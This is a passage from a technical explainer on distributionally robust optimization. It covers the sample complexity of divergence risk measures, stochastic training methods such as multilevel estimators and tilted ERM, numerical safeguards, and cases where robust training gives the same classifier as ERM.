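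| KL | 1/log n | about 44,000 times (from 0.01 to 0.005, at ε = 0.1) |

The last entry follows from the rare loss in the section on KL balls, which had a probability of one in six million and a KL risk of 0.01. A loss of 1 with a KL risk of 0.005 has a probability of about one in 260 billion. No realistic dataset is large enough to rule out such an event, so no one can guarantee an estimate that precise for every bounded loss.

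The constants matter too. CVaR has the same rate as the average, but Li's bound for it grows like 1/(1 − α). At level 0.95, this means about 20 times as much data for the same precision, which is expected because CVaR then uses only one loss in 20.

These rates are for the worst possible P. For a fixed P that meets certain smoothness conditions, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that the error of the trained parameters eventually falls like 1/√n. A KL risk can therefore be easy to estimate when there are no very large, very rare losses. The sample can't establish whether such losses exist, so that has to come from knowledge of the problem.

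### From one model to a trained one

A separate difficulty is that training searches over many models. For classification with a loss of 1 for each error, the robust risk is φ of the error rate, and φ is steep near zero, so a small mistake in estimating the error rate becomes a larger one in the risk. In a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1, for example, error rates of 0.1% and 0.2% give risks of about 1.1% and 1.6%.

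*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) studies how this steepness affects the amount of data needed to learn a classifier. (The Cressie–Read family consists of the power divergences, with KL as a limiting case.) The paper notes that the argument behind Duchi and Namkoong's rates doesn't cover every family of classifiers with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of a family's flexibility. According to the paper, Zhou and Liu (2023) gave the first bounds that cover all such families for chi-squared balls. It also raises the question of whether such bounds reduce to the classical ones as the radius goes to 0.

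Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, base their bounds on the training algorithm instead of the family of models. Take n pairs of examples and toss a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set and which into the validation set. They prove that the expected gap between the validation risk and the training risk is at most

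L√(2I).

Here I measures how much the trained model's predictions on all 2n examples reveal about the coin tosses, and L measures how much the risk of a fixed model can vary with the tosses. A model that memorises its training data has a large I. If the predictions reveal nothing about the tosses, the expected gap is zero, even though the worst-case weights differ between the two sets.

The risk measure affects the bound through L. For losses between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes the average by at most 1/n and CVaR by at most 1/((1 − α)n). At level 0.95, the bound for CVaR is therefore 20 times the bound for the average. In a chi-squared ball, a single example can get a weight of about √(εn), and an argument based on replacing one example gives a value of L that doesn't shrink with n. Futami and Fujisawa obtain a sharper bound by using the combined size of all the weights.

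The training and validation sets have equal size, so adapting λ and μ biases both risks downward equally, and the bias cancels when the two are compared. Similar risks on the two sets therefore don't show that either is close to the true risk, and Futami and Fujisawa add a separate term for the difference from the true risk.

### Heavy-tailed gains and a reversed divergence

Van Parys and Zwart prove that a KL ball gives, in a certain sense, the best cautious estimate of the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity. This is compatible with the infinite KL risk of heavy-tailed losses because the heavy tail in their setting is on the good side, and they reverse the order of the arguments in the divergence.

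They estimate the mean of a revenue that is never negative but may occasionally be very large. To guard against overestimating it, they take the lowest mean over all Q with KL(P_n, Q) ≤ ε, where P_n is the empirical distribution of the sample. KL(P_n, Q) is the average of log(dP_n/dQ) over the sample. When Q puts all its probability on the sample points, this is the divergence given by f(w) = −log w + w − 1, with weights w = dQ/dP_n.

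After the reversal, f gives an infinite penalty for reducing a weight to zero, so Q must give every observation some weight. The penalty for a large weight grows only in proportion to the weight. Moving a fraction δ of the probability to a new point adds −log(1 − δ) to the divergence, however extreme the point is. For a loss without an upper limit, the worst case would therefore be infinite at every positive radius, even if the loss had light tails. Revenue avoids this problem because its worst possible value is known to be zero.

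Reversing the arguments makes sense because of a result in probability theory called Sanov's theorem. The probability that n draws from Q look like the observed sample is roughly exp(−n KL(P_n, Q)). The reversed ball thus contains the distributions that could have produced the data with a probability of at least about exp(−εn). For n ≥ 2 and εn > 1, Van Parys and Zwart prove that the probability of overestimating the mean is at most

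(e·εn·log n + e²) exp(−εn).

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.9%. The bound holds for every nonnegative distribution with a finite mean, even if its variance and other higher moments are infinite.

They also prove that when revenue has a power-law tail, any estimator with the same asymptotic guarantee is, with probability approaching 1, at least as cautious as their own would be with a slightly smaller radius. Their estimator isn't unduly pessimistic if ε shrinks to 0, because the probability that it underestimates the mean by a fixed amount then falls exponentially in n, at the same rate as for the ordinary sample mean.

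Suppose a sample has 100 revenues of 1, and one of them changes to 101. The table shows cautious estimates of the mean with a KL radius of 0.02 and a chi-squared radius of 0.04. These radii match for small changes in the weights.

| Estimate | All revenues are 1 | One revenue is 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 1 | 2 |
| Mean minus √0.04 standard deviations | 1 | 0.01 |
| Chi-squared ball | 1 | 1 |
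| KL ball, usual order | 1 | 1 |
| KL ball, reversed order | 0.98 | 1.05 |

With the variance penalty, the high outlier lowers the estimate to below every revenue in the sample. The chi-squared ball and the usual KL ball can give the outlier zero weight. With the arguments of the KL divergence reversed, the outlier keeps about 5% of its normal weight and raises the estimate slightly. That estimate is below 1 in the other column because Q can also put some probability on a revenue of zero, which does not occur in the sample.

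Van Parys and Zwart observe the same weakness of variance regularisation in simulations with Pareto revenues of exponent 3. The probability of underestimating the mean by more than 0.3 fell exponentially with n for the reversed KL ball but much more slowly for variance regularisation.

Li shows that the sample size needed can depend on whether Q may put probability on values outside the sample. For the reversed divergence, which he calls Burg entropy, f(x)/x stays bounded. He proves that if Q has to stay on the support of P, no fixed sample size is enough for every bounded loss, because an arbitrarily rare loss can change the worst case by a fixed amount. If Q may also put probability elsewhere in the known range, a sample size that doesn't depend on P is again enough.

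The approach therefore needs a known limit on how large the loss can be. For losses with heavy tails in both directions, Van Parys and Zwart expect that one would have to assume at least a finite moment of some order above 1.

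## How is a model trained on such an objective?

The dual formula turns a divergence risk measure into an average over examples, and training minimises this average over λ, μ and the model's parameters together. Ordinary gradient descent can do this when the dataset is small enough to process in full at every step. Large models train on small random batches, for which the two obvious methods each have a drawback. Training λ and μ along with the model gives gradients that are right on average but can be extremely noisy. Recomputing λ and μ for every batch gives steadier gradients, but they are the gradients of a less cautious objective.

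### The plain algorithm

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and η = λμ for the reference loss from the second section. The objective is then

λε + η + λ E g((X − η)/λ).

Training η is better than training μ. When the loss is convex in θ, the objective is jointly convex in θ, λ and η, as mentioned in the second section, and this keeps gradient descent from getting stuck in a poor local minimum. With μ in place of η, the objective isn't jointly convex even when the loss is constant. The loss is convex for a linear classifier with the log loss, but generally not for a neural network.

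One step of gradient descent, with step sizes a, b and c, looks like this:

```
compute the loss x_i of the current model on each example
y_i = (x_i − η)/λ
w_i = weight from the table below
θ ← θ − a · average of (w_i · gradient of x_i)
η ← η − b · (1 − average of w_i)
λ ← λ − c · (ε − average of f(w_i))
```

| Risk measure | Weight w_i | f(w_i) |
|---|---|---|
| KL | exp(y_i) | w_i log w_i − w_i + 1 |
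| Chi-squared | 1 + y_i/2, or 0 if that is negative | (w_i − 1)² |
| CVaR | 1/(1 − α) if x_i > η, otherwise 0 | 0 (leave out the λ step) |

If the weights average more than 1, the η step raises η, which lowers the weights. If their divergence is below ε, the λ step lowers λ, which makes the weights rise more steeply with the loss. The steps leave η and λ unchanged when the weights average 1 and their divergence equals ε.

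One can also solve for η and λ exactly at every step and then update only θ. For KL and chi-squared, this takes a one-dimensional search; for CVaR, it takes a sort. The θ step stays the same because small changes in η and λ around their best values have no first-order effect on the objective. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Levy, Carmon, Duchi and Sidford (2020), gives a running time of order n log n for finding the weights for n losses, which is usually small compared with the time needed to compute the gradients.

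### Numerical safeguards

KL needs exponentials of X/λ, which easily overflow. At λ = 0.1, a loss of 11 gives exp(110), which is too large for a 32-bit number. The standard remedy, known as *log-sum-exp*, subtracts the largest loss m first:

log E exp(X/λ) = m/λ + log E exp((X − m)/λ).

No exponent on the right is above 0, so nothing can overflow.

λ also needs a floor, since the formula divides by it. Raising λ to a floor λ_min can't increase the penalised worst case, and it increases the term λε by at most ελ_min. The floor therefore raises the computed risk by at most ελ_min. With ε = 0.25 and a floor of 0.02, the error is at most 0.005. Levy and colleagues use this for chi-squared, and also cap λ. For losses between 0 and B, the best λ is never above B/ε.

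For CVaR, the difficulty is the kink at η. Levy and colleagues smooth it by adding a small KL penalty with coefficient λ, while keeping the cap on the weights. The penalty lowers the risk value by at most λ log(1/(1 − α)), which is about 0.03 when α = 0.95 and λ = 0.01.

### Noise from one method, bias from the other

If η and λ are trained variables, each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, as in ERM, but the estimate can have high variance. In the ten-loss sample with a KL radius of 0.25, the best values are λ ≈ 6.1 and η ≈ 3.1, and the loss of 11 has a weight of 3.64. If λ falls to 1 while η stays the same, that weight becomes exp(7.9), or about 2,700. A batch that contains the example then produces a very large step, while the other batches barely change the model.

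Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, report that stochastic gradient descent on the dual formula failed in extensive simulations, with or without a floor on λ that shrank during training. *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) also reports experimental evidence that λ is likely to approach 0.

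The variance can even be infinite at the best λ and η. For a standard exponential loss, the KL weights have infinite variance once the radius exceeds about 0.31, although the KL risk is finite at every radius.

The alternative is to treat each batch as a small dataset and compute worst-case weights for it alone. No weight can then exceed the batch size. But the resulting estimate of the worst-case loss is too low on average because, as the previous section explained for samples, η and λ adapt to the losses that happen to be in the batch. If a batch doesn't include the loss of 11, reweighting that batch can't account for it.

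| Batch size (drawn with replacement) | Average KL risk of a batch, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 3.88 |
| 100 | 4.61 |
| Full objective | 4.64 |

With batches of one, the method is ERM at any radius. The bias can also change which model has the lower risk. A model with a loss of 3 on every example has a risk of 3 at every batch size. The ten-loss model's risk is above 3 under the full objective but only 2.61 with batches of two.

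### How large the batches need to be

Levy and colleagues bound this bias for losses between 0 and B. Let s = 1 − α be the tail share for CVaR and b the batch size. Up to constant factors, the bias is at most

- B/√(sb) for CVaR,
- B√((1 + ε)(log b)/b) for a chi-squared ball,
- B²/(λb) for a chi-squared penalty at a fixed rate λ.

For CVaR at level 0.95, a batch of 500 has about 25 examples in its tail, and the bound is about a fifth of B. The bias can come close to these bounds when the loss takes only two values. If the quantiles of the loss change smoothly, the bias falls at a rate of 1/b for all three.

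The variance of the gradient also falls like 1/b for CVaR and for the chi-squared penalty. For the chi-squared ball, it may not fall at all. Levy and colleagues show that for every batch size there is a problem in which the variance is at least of order ε. They therefore handle the ball through the penalty, training λ together with the model. They split the allowed range of λ into intervals whose ends differ by a factor of two, train on each interval in turn, and keep the best result.

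Their *multilevel* estimator gets the accuracy of a large batch from a small average number of examples. It draws a random number J, equal to j with probability 2^(−j) up to a maximum, and then a batch of size 2^J b₀, where b₀ is a small starting size. It takes the gradient on the first b₀ examples and adds a correction, which is the gradient on the whole batch minus the average of the gradients on its two halves, divided by the probability of that J. Each correction estimates how one doubling of the batch size changes the gradient. In the ten-loss sample, doubling the batch from one example to two adds 0.61 to the average risk. On average, the correction adds up the changes from all the doublings, which brings the estimate to the value for the largest batch. Starting from 10 examples, the estimator matches batches of 10,240 while using an average of 110 examples per step.

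The next table gives the number of gradient evaluations needed to get within δ of the best objective value, for a convex loss and n training examples. Levy and colleagues leave out constants, logarithms and the scale of the problem.

| Method | CVaR | Chi-squared penalty | Chi-squared ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data at every step | n/δ² | n/δ² | n/δ² |
| Stochastic gradients on the dual formula | 1/(s²δ²) | 1/(λ²δ²) | no guarantee |
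| A stored weight for every example | n/δ² | not given | (1 + nε)/δ² |
| Multilevel estimator | 1/(sδ²) | 1/(λδ²) | ε/δ³ |
| Lower limit for any method | 1/(sδ²) | 1/(λδ²) | ε/δ² |

At level 0.95, 1/s is 20, so the multilevel method's bound for CVaR is one-twentieth of the bound for stochastic gradients on the dual formula. The lower limits apply to the hardest problems, for methods that learn about the data by drawing random examples. For the chi-squared ball, Levy and colleagues left open whether the true rate is ε/δ³, ε/δ² or something in between.

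### What happened in practice

Levy and colleagues tested the methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. To get within 2% of the best objective value, processing all the data at every step took 27 to 36 times as much work as using batches of 50 to 5,000 examples on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times as much on the digits.

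| Method, chi-squared penalty | ImageNet, minutes | Digits, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 10 | 850 | target not reached |
| Batches of 50 | 116 | 24 |
| Batches of 5,000 | 16.5 | 4.4 |
| All data | 380 | 37 |
| Multilevel, starting from 10 | target not reached | target not reached |

Training with batches of 10 required 7 passes over ImageNet, compared with 180 for the full-data method, but each pass took about two hours because small batches use parallel hardware inefficiently.

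The multilevel method did worst although it has the best guarantee, because its gradients are noisier and the bias it removes was already small. Batches larger than 10 came close to the best objective value in every test except the chi-squared ball on the digits. Levy and colleagues found that the bias of the risk itself was as large as their theory predicts, but the models that minimise the batch objective and the full objective were more alike than expected. Plain batches of a few hundred or a few thousand are therefore a sensible default for problems like these, with an occasional check on the full objective. The experiments don't show that the same holds for a network trained from scratch.

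For CVaR, the batch method averages the k highest losses in each batch. Levy and colleagues note that Kawaguchi and Lu proposed the same procedure in 2020 without relating it to CVaR.

### Keeping a weight for every example

Another way to avoid the batch bias is to store a probability for each training example and update it throughout training. Namkoong and Duchi treat training as a game between the model, which lowers the weighted loss, and the probabilities, which raise it. Each round has three steps:

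1. Draw an example i with its current probability p_i, and take an ordinary gradient step on it.
2. Raise p_i in proportion to the example's loss divided by p_i. The division makes up for how seldom the method draws unlikely examples.
3. Move all the probabilities back into the divergence ball.

For chi-squared, Namkoong and Duchi store the n probabilities in a search tree that keeps running sums, so the third step takes on the order of log n operations per round and doesn't have to update every probability individually. They also set a minimum for each probability, because dividing by a tiny p_i would bring the variance problem back.

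The guarantee assumes a convex loss and is most useful for a radius of order 1/n, which suits a confidence bound on the average loss. The number of rounds is then about the same as for ERM. With a fixed radius, such as one meant to cover a subgroup, the bound grows in proportion to nε and exceeds the full-data bound once ε is well above 1. On about 724,000 news articles, the method quickly came within about 2% of the best objective value, but full gradient descent eventually reached a lower value.

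*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of game for CVaR. Uniform sampling wastes much of each batch. At level 0.95, only about 5 examples in a batch of 100 contribute to the gradient, and the formula multiplies each of those by 20. The paper's method instead draws hard examples more often and takes an ordinary, unweighted step on each.

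Each example has a score that starts at 1. After drawing an example with probability q and observing its loss L, the method multiplies the score by exp(cL/q), where c is a step size. It converts the scores to probabilities through a distribution over subsets of size k = (1 − α)n, which ensures that no example's probability exceeds 1/k, the CVaR cap. Training therefore starts as ERM and gradually shifts toward the examples with the highest losses.

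The sampler's guarantee requires on the order of n log n/δ² steps, since the method can identify a hard example only by visiting it. The guarantee also assumes that training can nearly minimise any weighted average loss. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable in general for non-convex losses and rely on the practical success of stochastic gradient descent. According to Levy and colleagues, the method does better in practice than stochastic gradients on the dual formula, despite its weaker worst-case bound.

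### Tilted ERM: fixing λ

Tilted ERM, Li and colleagues' method from the second section, minimises the entropic risk λ log E exp(X/λ). Because λ is fixed, it can't shrink to 0 during training.

The entropic risk computed on a batch is still biased because of the logarithm. At λ = 6.1, the ten-loss sample has an entropic risk of 3.12, while batches of two give 2.33 on average. But for a fixed λ, the model that minimises λ log E exp(X/λ) also minimises E exp(X/λ). The latter is a plain average, so ERM with exp(X/λ) as the loss has unbiased gradients at any batch size.

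The drawback is again variance, which now depends on E exp(2X/λ). When the loss X has a standard exponential distribution, the objective is finite for λ above 1, but the weights have finite variance only for λ above 2. The gradients also shrink greatly as the losses fall, so a step size that works early in training may be far too small later. Dividing the gradients by a running average of exp(X/λ) over recent batches compensates for this, but adds a small bias while the average lags behind the model.

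A fixed λ doesn't keep the size of the reweighting fixed, as explained in the second section. Levy and colleagues still suggest tuning λ directly on validation data in many cases, because people rarely know the right radius in advance.

### Neural networks and newer methods

With a non-convex loss, guarantees usually concern finding a point where the objective is nearly flat, which may be far from the best model. They commonly assume that the loss is *weakly convex*, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic makes it convex. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a general 2019 result by Davis and Drusvyatskiy that, for such losses, the stochastic subgradient method brings the gradient of a smoothed objective down to size δ in on the order of δ⁻⁴ steps. For convex losses, the method gets within δ of the optimum in on the order of δ⁻² steps.

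The general result also covers the batch objective here, although that paper's set of distributions isn't an f-divergence ball. A worst-case weighted average of weakly convex losses is weakly convex, and each batch gives an unbiased gradient of the batch objective. Levy and colleagues' bias bounds don't require convexity either, so they still limit how far the batch objective lies below the full one.

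Kuhn and colleagues list further methods, including a subgradient method by Zhu and co-authors (2023) with convergence rates for weakly convex losses. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) keeps a hard limit on the divergence, and *Differentially Private Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds privacy protection for the training data. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) analyses an adaptive method with momentum, which is closer to how people train deep networks. Its error bound includes the gap between the current weights and the best weights for the current model, so the weights must stay close to the best ones as the model changes. Work on language models also uses the dual formula, for example *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative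 Reward* (2025).

For convex losses with CVaR or a chi-squared penalty, the guarantees of Levy and colleagues match the lower bounds, so no newer method of this kind can improve on them by more than constant and logarithmic factors. No method has been shown to be similarly close to optimal for neural networks. The guarantees for neural networks rely on different assumptions and different measures of success, so we can't rank the methods by comparing their rates.

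### Signs of trouble in a training run

The *effective sample size*, n divided by the average of w_i², is a useful check on the weights. It equals n when all weights are 1 and drops to 1 when one example has all the weight. For the ten-loss sample with a KL radius of 0.25, it is about 5.6. A chi-squared ball keeps it at or above n/(1 + ε), and CVaR keeps it at or above (1 − α)n. A KL ball gives a much weaker guarantee. At radius 2.30, one example out of 1,000 can receive 43% of the probability, which lowers the effective sample size to about 5.

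If λ keeps falling to its floor, the radius may be too large for the batch. In a batch of b losses, only the largest counts (the degenerate case from the second section) once ε reaches log b for KL or b − 1 for chi-squared, or α reaches 1 − 1/b for CVaR. At the settings that cover any group with 1% of the data, all three measures therefore equal the largest loss in every batch of up to 100 examples. Training then minimises the expected maximum of b random losses, and increasing the radius further has no effect.

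λ also falls for a harmless reason. It has the units of the loss, so it shrinks as the model learns and the losses move closer together. Dividing λ by the standard deviation of the losses separates the two cases. For a chi-squared ball this ratio should stay near 1/(2√ε) as long as no weight is zero, and a ratio that heads to 0 means that the weights are concentrating on the maximum.

Even when the weights are spread over many examples, one example can dominate the gradient, because hard examples often have large gradients as well as large weights. One can detect this by computing w_i times the size of example i's gradient for each example and logging the largest value as a share of the batch total. Larger batches and a smaller radius both help. One can also cap the KL weights at a chosen value, as Levy and colleagues do when they smooth CVaR. The result is still a divergence risk measure,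 with an f that is infinite above the cap, so the objective remains well defined. Clipping the gradients does not guarantee a well-defined objective. It helps to inspect the dominant examples before changing any setting, because a wrong label produces the same pattern as a rare but genuine case.

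## When does the new objective leave the classifier unchanged?

Training on a divergence risk measure sometimes gives the same classifier as training on the average loss. This happens when the loss depends only on whether a prediction is right or wrong, because the risk then depends only on the error rate. It can also happen when the model can fit every training example, since no large losses remain to reweight.

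### Counting errors

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. A model with error rate t then has a divergence risk of φ(t), where φ is the fundamental function. If φ rises with t, the model with the fewest errors also has the lowest risk.

To prove that it does, take two error rates t < u with φ(t) < 1, and a set of cases with probability t inside a larger set with probability u. Some Q in the ball gives the smaller set probability φ(t). We can assume that Q spreads the remaining 1 − φ(t) evenly over all other cases, because f is convex and evening out the weights never increases the divergence. Under this Q, the larger set has probability

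φ(t) + (u − t)(1 − φ(t))/(1 − t),

which is more than φ(t). Since φ(u) is at least this large, φ(u) > φ(t).

In a chi-squared ball of radius 1, for example, error rates of 5% and 10% become worst-case error rates of 27% and 40%, so the order is preserved. The order can be lost only through ties, which occur once the worst-case error rate φ reaches 1. That happens at an error rate of 1/(1 + ε) for chi-squared, exp(−ε) for KL and 1 − α for CVaR. At the settings that cover any group with a tenth of the data, all three thresholds are 10%. Every classifier with an error rate of 10% or more then has a worst-case error rate of 100%, because the group could consist entirely of its errors.

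Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved this for f-divergence balls around both the true distribution and a sample. This means that in practice, choosing a regularisation strength by worst-case error rate on held-out data gives the same result as choosing it by the ordinary error rate, apart from ties.

### Training on a surrogate loss

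Classifiers are usually trained on a smoother substitute for the error count, such as the log loss. This *surrogate* takes many values, so the proof above doesn't apply, but Hu and colleagues show that the robust objective can still lead to the same classifier.

If the true distribution P is known, the model class contains every (measurable) function of the input, and f is differentiable, then the model with the lowest divergence risk makes the same predictions as the error-minimising classifier for P on every input that has positive probability under the worst-case distribution. This also requires a surrogate loss that treats the classes symmetrically and is *classification-calibrated*, which means that minimising its average over all functions gives the classifier with the fewest errors. The log, hinge and exponential losses all qualify.

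With a calibrated loss, the robust model predicts the more likely label for every input. Suppose it predicted the less likely label for some input. The more likely label would then have the larger loss, so the worst-case distribution Q would give it at least as much weight as the other label, and it would still be the more likely one under Q. But the robust model also minimises the average loss under Q, so a calibrated loss would make it predict the more likely label, which contradicts the assumption.

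The model's probabilities can change even when its classifications don't. Suppose every example has the same input, and the label is positive 70% of the time. ERM with the log loss predicts 70%. With a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1, the robust model predicts 55.5%, which gives the same classification with less confidence. At a radius of about 0.19 or more, it predicts 50%, which is a tie.

For finite samples and restricted model classes, Hu and colleagues prove a result about models with a single numerical output, including binary classifiers. Wherever robust training reaches a point with zero gradient, ERM with some steeper loss also has zero gradient. The slope of the steeper loss is the original slope times the worst-case weight, which never falls as the loss grows.

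For KL, the weight is proportional to exp(X/λ). Let m be the margin, which is positive for a correct prediction and grows with the model's confidence. At λ = 1, exponentiating the log loss log(1 + exp(−m)) gives 1 + exp(−m), the exponential loss plus a constant, so robust training amounts to ERM with the exponential loss.

A steeper version of a convex calibrated loss is usually calibrated too, and under KL it always is. Robust training therefore still aims for the fewest errors under P. When the classifier must come from a restricted class, however, minimizing two different calibrated losses can give different classifiers. Hu and colleagues expect the steeper loss to do more harm than good, because it is more sensitive to outliers.

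In regression, training and testing often use the same loss, so a steeper training loss can produce real robustness. Suppose a model must predict one number for ten cases, nine with a true value of 0 and one with a true value of 10. With squared error, ERM predicts 1. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.25 allows the probability of the last case to rise from 10% to 25%, which makes the robust prediction 2.5. That prediction is better if cases like the last one become more common, but worse if the 10 is a typing error.

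### Criterion collapse

Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, calls it *criterion collapse* when optimising one criterion also optimises another. He shows that under the 0–1 loss, the model with the fewest errors also minimises any quantile of the loss, CVaR, the entropic risk and the power-divergence measures. The same holds for risk measures given by the general dual formula that Fröhlich and Williamson use. Holland says that each of these last measures has exactly the same set of best models as the error rate, but this overlooks that models with different error rates can tie when their worst-case error rate is 1.

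He also proves that in binary classification, if the class contains every function and the surrogate loss is convex and calibrated, a model that minimises the entropic risk also minimises the error rate. Tilted ERM therefore cannot trade accuracy for another goal, such as fairness, when the model is flexible enough. The proof does not cover CVaR, because the flat part of CVaR's conjugate allows a model to minimise CVaR without minimising the error rate. Hu and colleagues' result for surrogates does not cover it either, because CVaR's f is not differentiable.

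With a restricted class, the two objectives can lead to very different classifiers. Holland constructs an example with only two classifiers, which always make opposite predictions. The first is right on most cases but confidently wrong on a rare outlier. The table gives the log losses when the outlier has probability 10% and is twice as far out as the other points.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
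|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 90% |
| Loss on ordinary cases | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Loss on the outlier | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Average loss | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| Chi-squared risk, ε = 2 | 2.17 | 2.13 |

At a radius of 2, robust training picks the second classifier, which is wrong nine times out of ten. The first classifier is better even in the worst case, with an error rate of 0.52 compared with 1. So a change of classifier is not by itself evidence of robustness.

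Holland trained image classifiers on four datasets and chose each method's setting by validation accuracy. For tilted ERM, the best setting reduced it to plain ERM in every trial, and all the methods had about the same test accuracy. These tests involved no distribution shift.

Using several classifiers can avoid collapse under the 0–1 loss, an idea Holland credits to earlier work by Zhai and co-authors. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong on a different tenth of the cases, so each has a CVaR of 1 at level 0.9. If the system picks one of the three at random for each case, the expected loss is 1/3 on 30% of the cases and 0 elsewhere. The CVaR therefore falls to 1/3, while the average error rate stays at 10%.

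Holland's alternative is to give up monotonicity. Flooding, for example, lowers the average training loss until it reaches a chosen threshold, and raises it again if it falls below. Holland proves that when perfect classification is possible, some threshold rules out every error-minimising classifier. Such criteria aren't coherent risk measures, because coherence requires monotonicity.

### Reweighting groups instead of examples

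Hu and colleagues trace the problem partly to the ambiguity set, which lets each example's weight vary separately. To address this, they sort the training data into groups and give all members of a group the same weight. The ambiguity set then limits how far each group's share may change, while the distribution within each group stays fixed. The user has to define the groups, for example by class, subcategory, or time and place of collection.

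For a small chi-squared ball, the worst-case error rate is now the average error rate plus √ε times the standard deviation of the group error rates. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. One model has an error rate of 8% in both, and another has 2% in one and 12% in the other. The second model has a lower average error rate, 7% against 8%, but at a radius of ε = 0.5 its worst-case error rate is 10.5%, while the first model's is still 8%. Reweighting the groups has reversed the ranking of the two models, which reweighting individual examples under the 0–1 loss can't do.

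Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL radius of 0.5. The table gives results for four of the datasets, with classes as groups. Each cell shows the ordinary error rate, then the worst-case error rate when only the class shares may change, both in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting examples | Reweighting classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4 / 62.3 | 26.7 / 53.5 | 33.4 / 36.7 |
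| Letter | 14.3 / 36.6 | 15.2 / 34.7 | 19.3 / 22.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |
| MNIST | 10.0 / 14.4 | 11.5 / 15.9 | 12.7 / 13.8 |

Reweighting examples gave a higher ordinary error rate than ERM on all eight datasets. Reweighting classes lowered the worst-case error rate on every dataset except Satimage, but usually clearly raised the ordinary error rate. The evaluation used the same divergence and radius as training, so these results show that the method achieves its own objective on new data, but not how it performs under a shift that actually occurred.

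### Models that fit every training example

If a model has zero loss on every training example, every reweighted average of those losses is also zero, so the model minimises both the average loss and every divergence risk. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) credit this observation to Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Usually many models fit the data perfectly, so reweighting could still affect which of them training finds.

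Experiments with fixed weights suggested that reweighting the loss often leaves the classifier unchanged. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data they had no clear relation to the share of test images that the networks classified as dogs. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

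*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training, as they do in DRO. The main idea is easiest to see in linear regression with more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one model that these steps can reach from a given starting point fits all the data. Any reweighting that drives the training error to zero therefore ends at the same model as ERM from that starting point.

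Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for regression with very wide neural networks, where the difference from ERM's prediction at any test point tends to 0 as the width grows. The proof assumes that every training example's weight approaches a positive limit, but chi-squared and CVaR can set weights to exactly zero. It also assumes that the network behaves almost like a linear model throughout training, and they acknowledge that ordinary networks may behave differently.

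For linear classification with the log loss, no finite parameters give zero loss. If the classes are separable, the parameters keep growing, and their direction approaches that of the *maximum-margin classifier*, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training point. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that fixed weights do not change this limit. Giving an example a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times, and copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

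Wang and colleagues showed that the cause is the shape of the loss, not the number of parameters. At a large margin m, an example with weight w adds about w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)) to the log loss. A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.6, which matters less as the margins grow. They propose a loss that falls like 1/m^α instead. The weight then divides the margin by w^(1/α), a constant factor that remains important however large the margins become.

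For two imbalanced classes and α = 1, Wang and colleagues prove that suitable weights bring the test error close to zero in large samples, while the maximum-margin classifier's error is at least 1/8. The weight on the smaller class must be about the cube of the imbalance ratio, so about 1,000 for a ratio of 10 to 1. In experiments with neural networks, their loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over reweighted cross-entropy. *Contextures* (2025) nevertheless repeats the conclusion that generalised reweighting can't improve on ERM. Its argument for linear models uses the squared loss, so it doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result for classification.

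### Keeping the effect of the weights

Early stopping can preserve the effect of weighting the loss because the weights change the order in which a model learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network could tell the large classes apart by step 40 but the small classes only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70.

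One explanation comes from a simplified model in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. If the large classes are R times the size of the small ones, distinctions among the large classes are about √R times as strong as those among the small ones. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size cancel this difference. Weighted and unweighted training still end at the same fit, so the benefit depends on stopping early enough.

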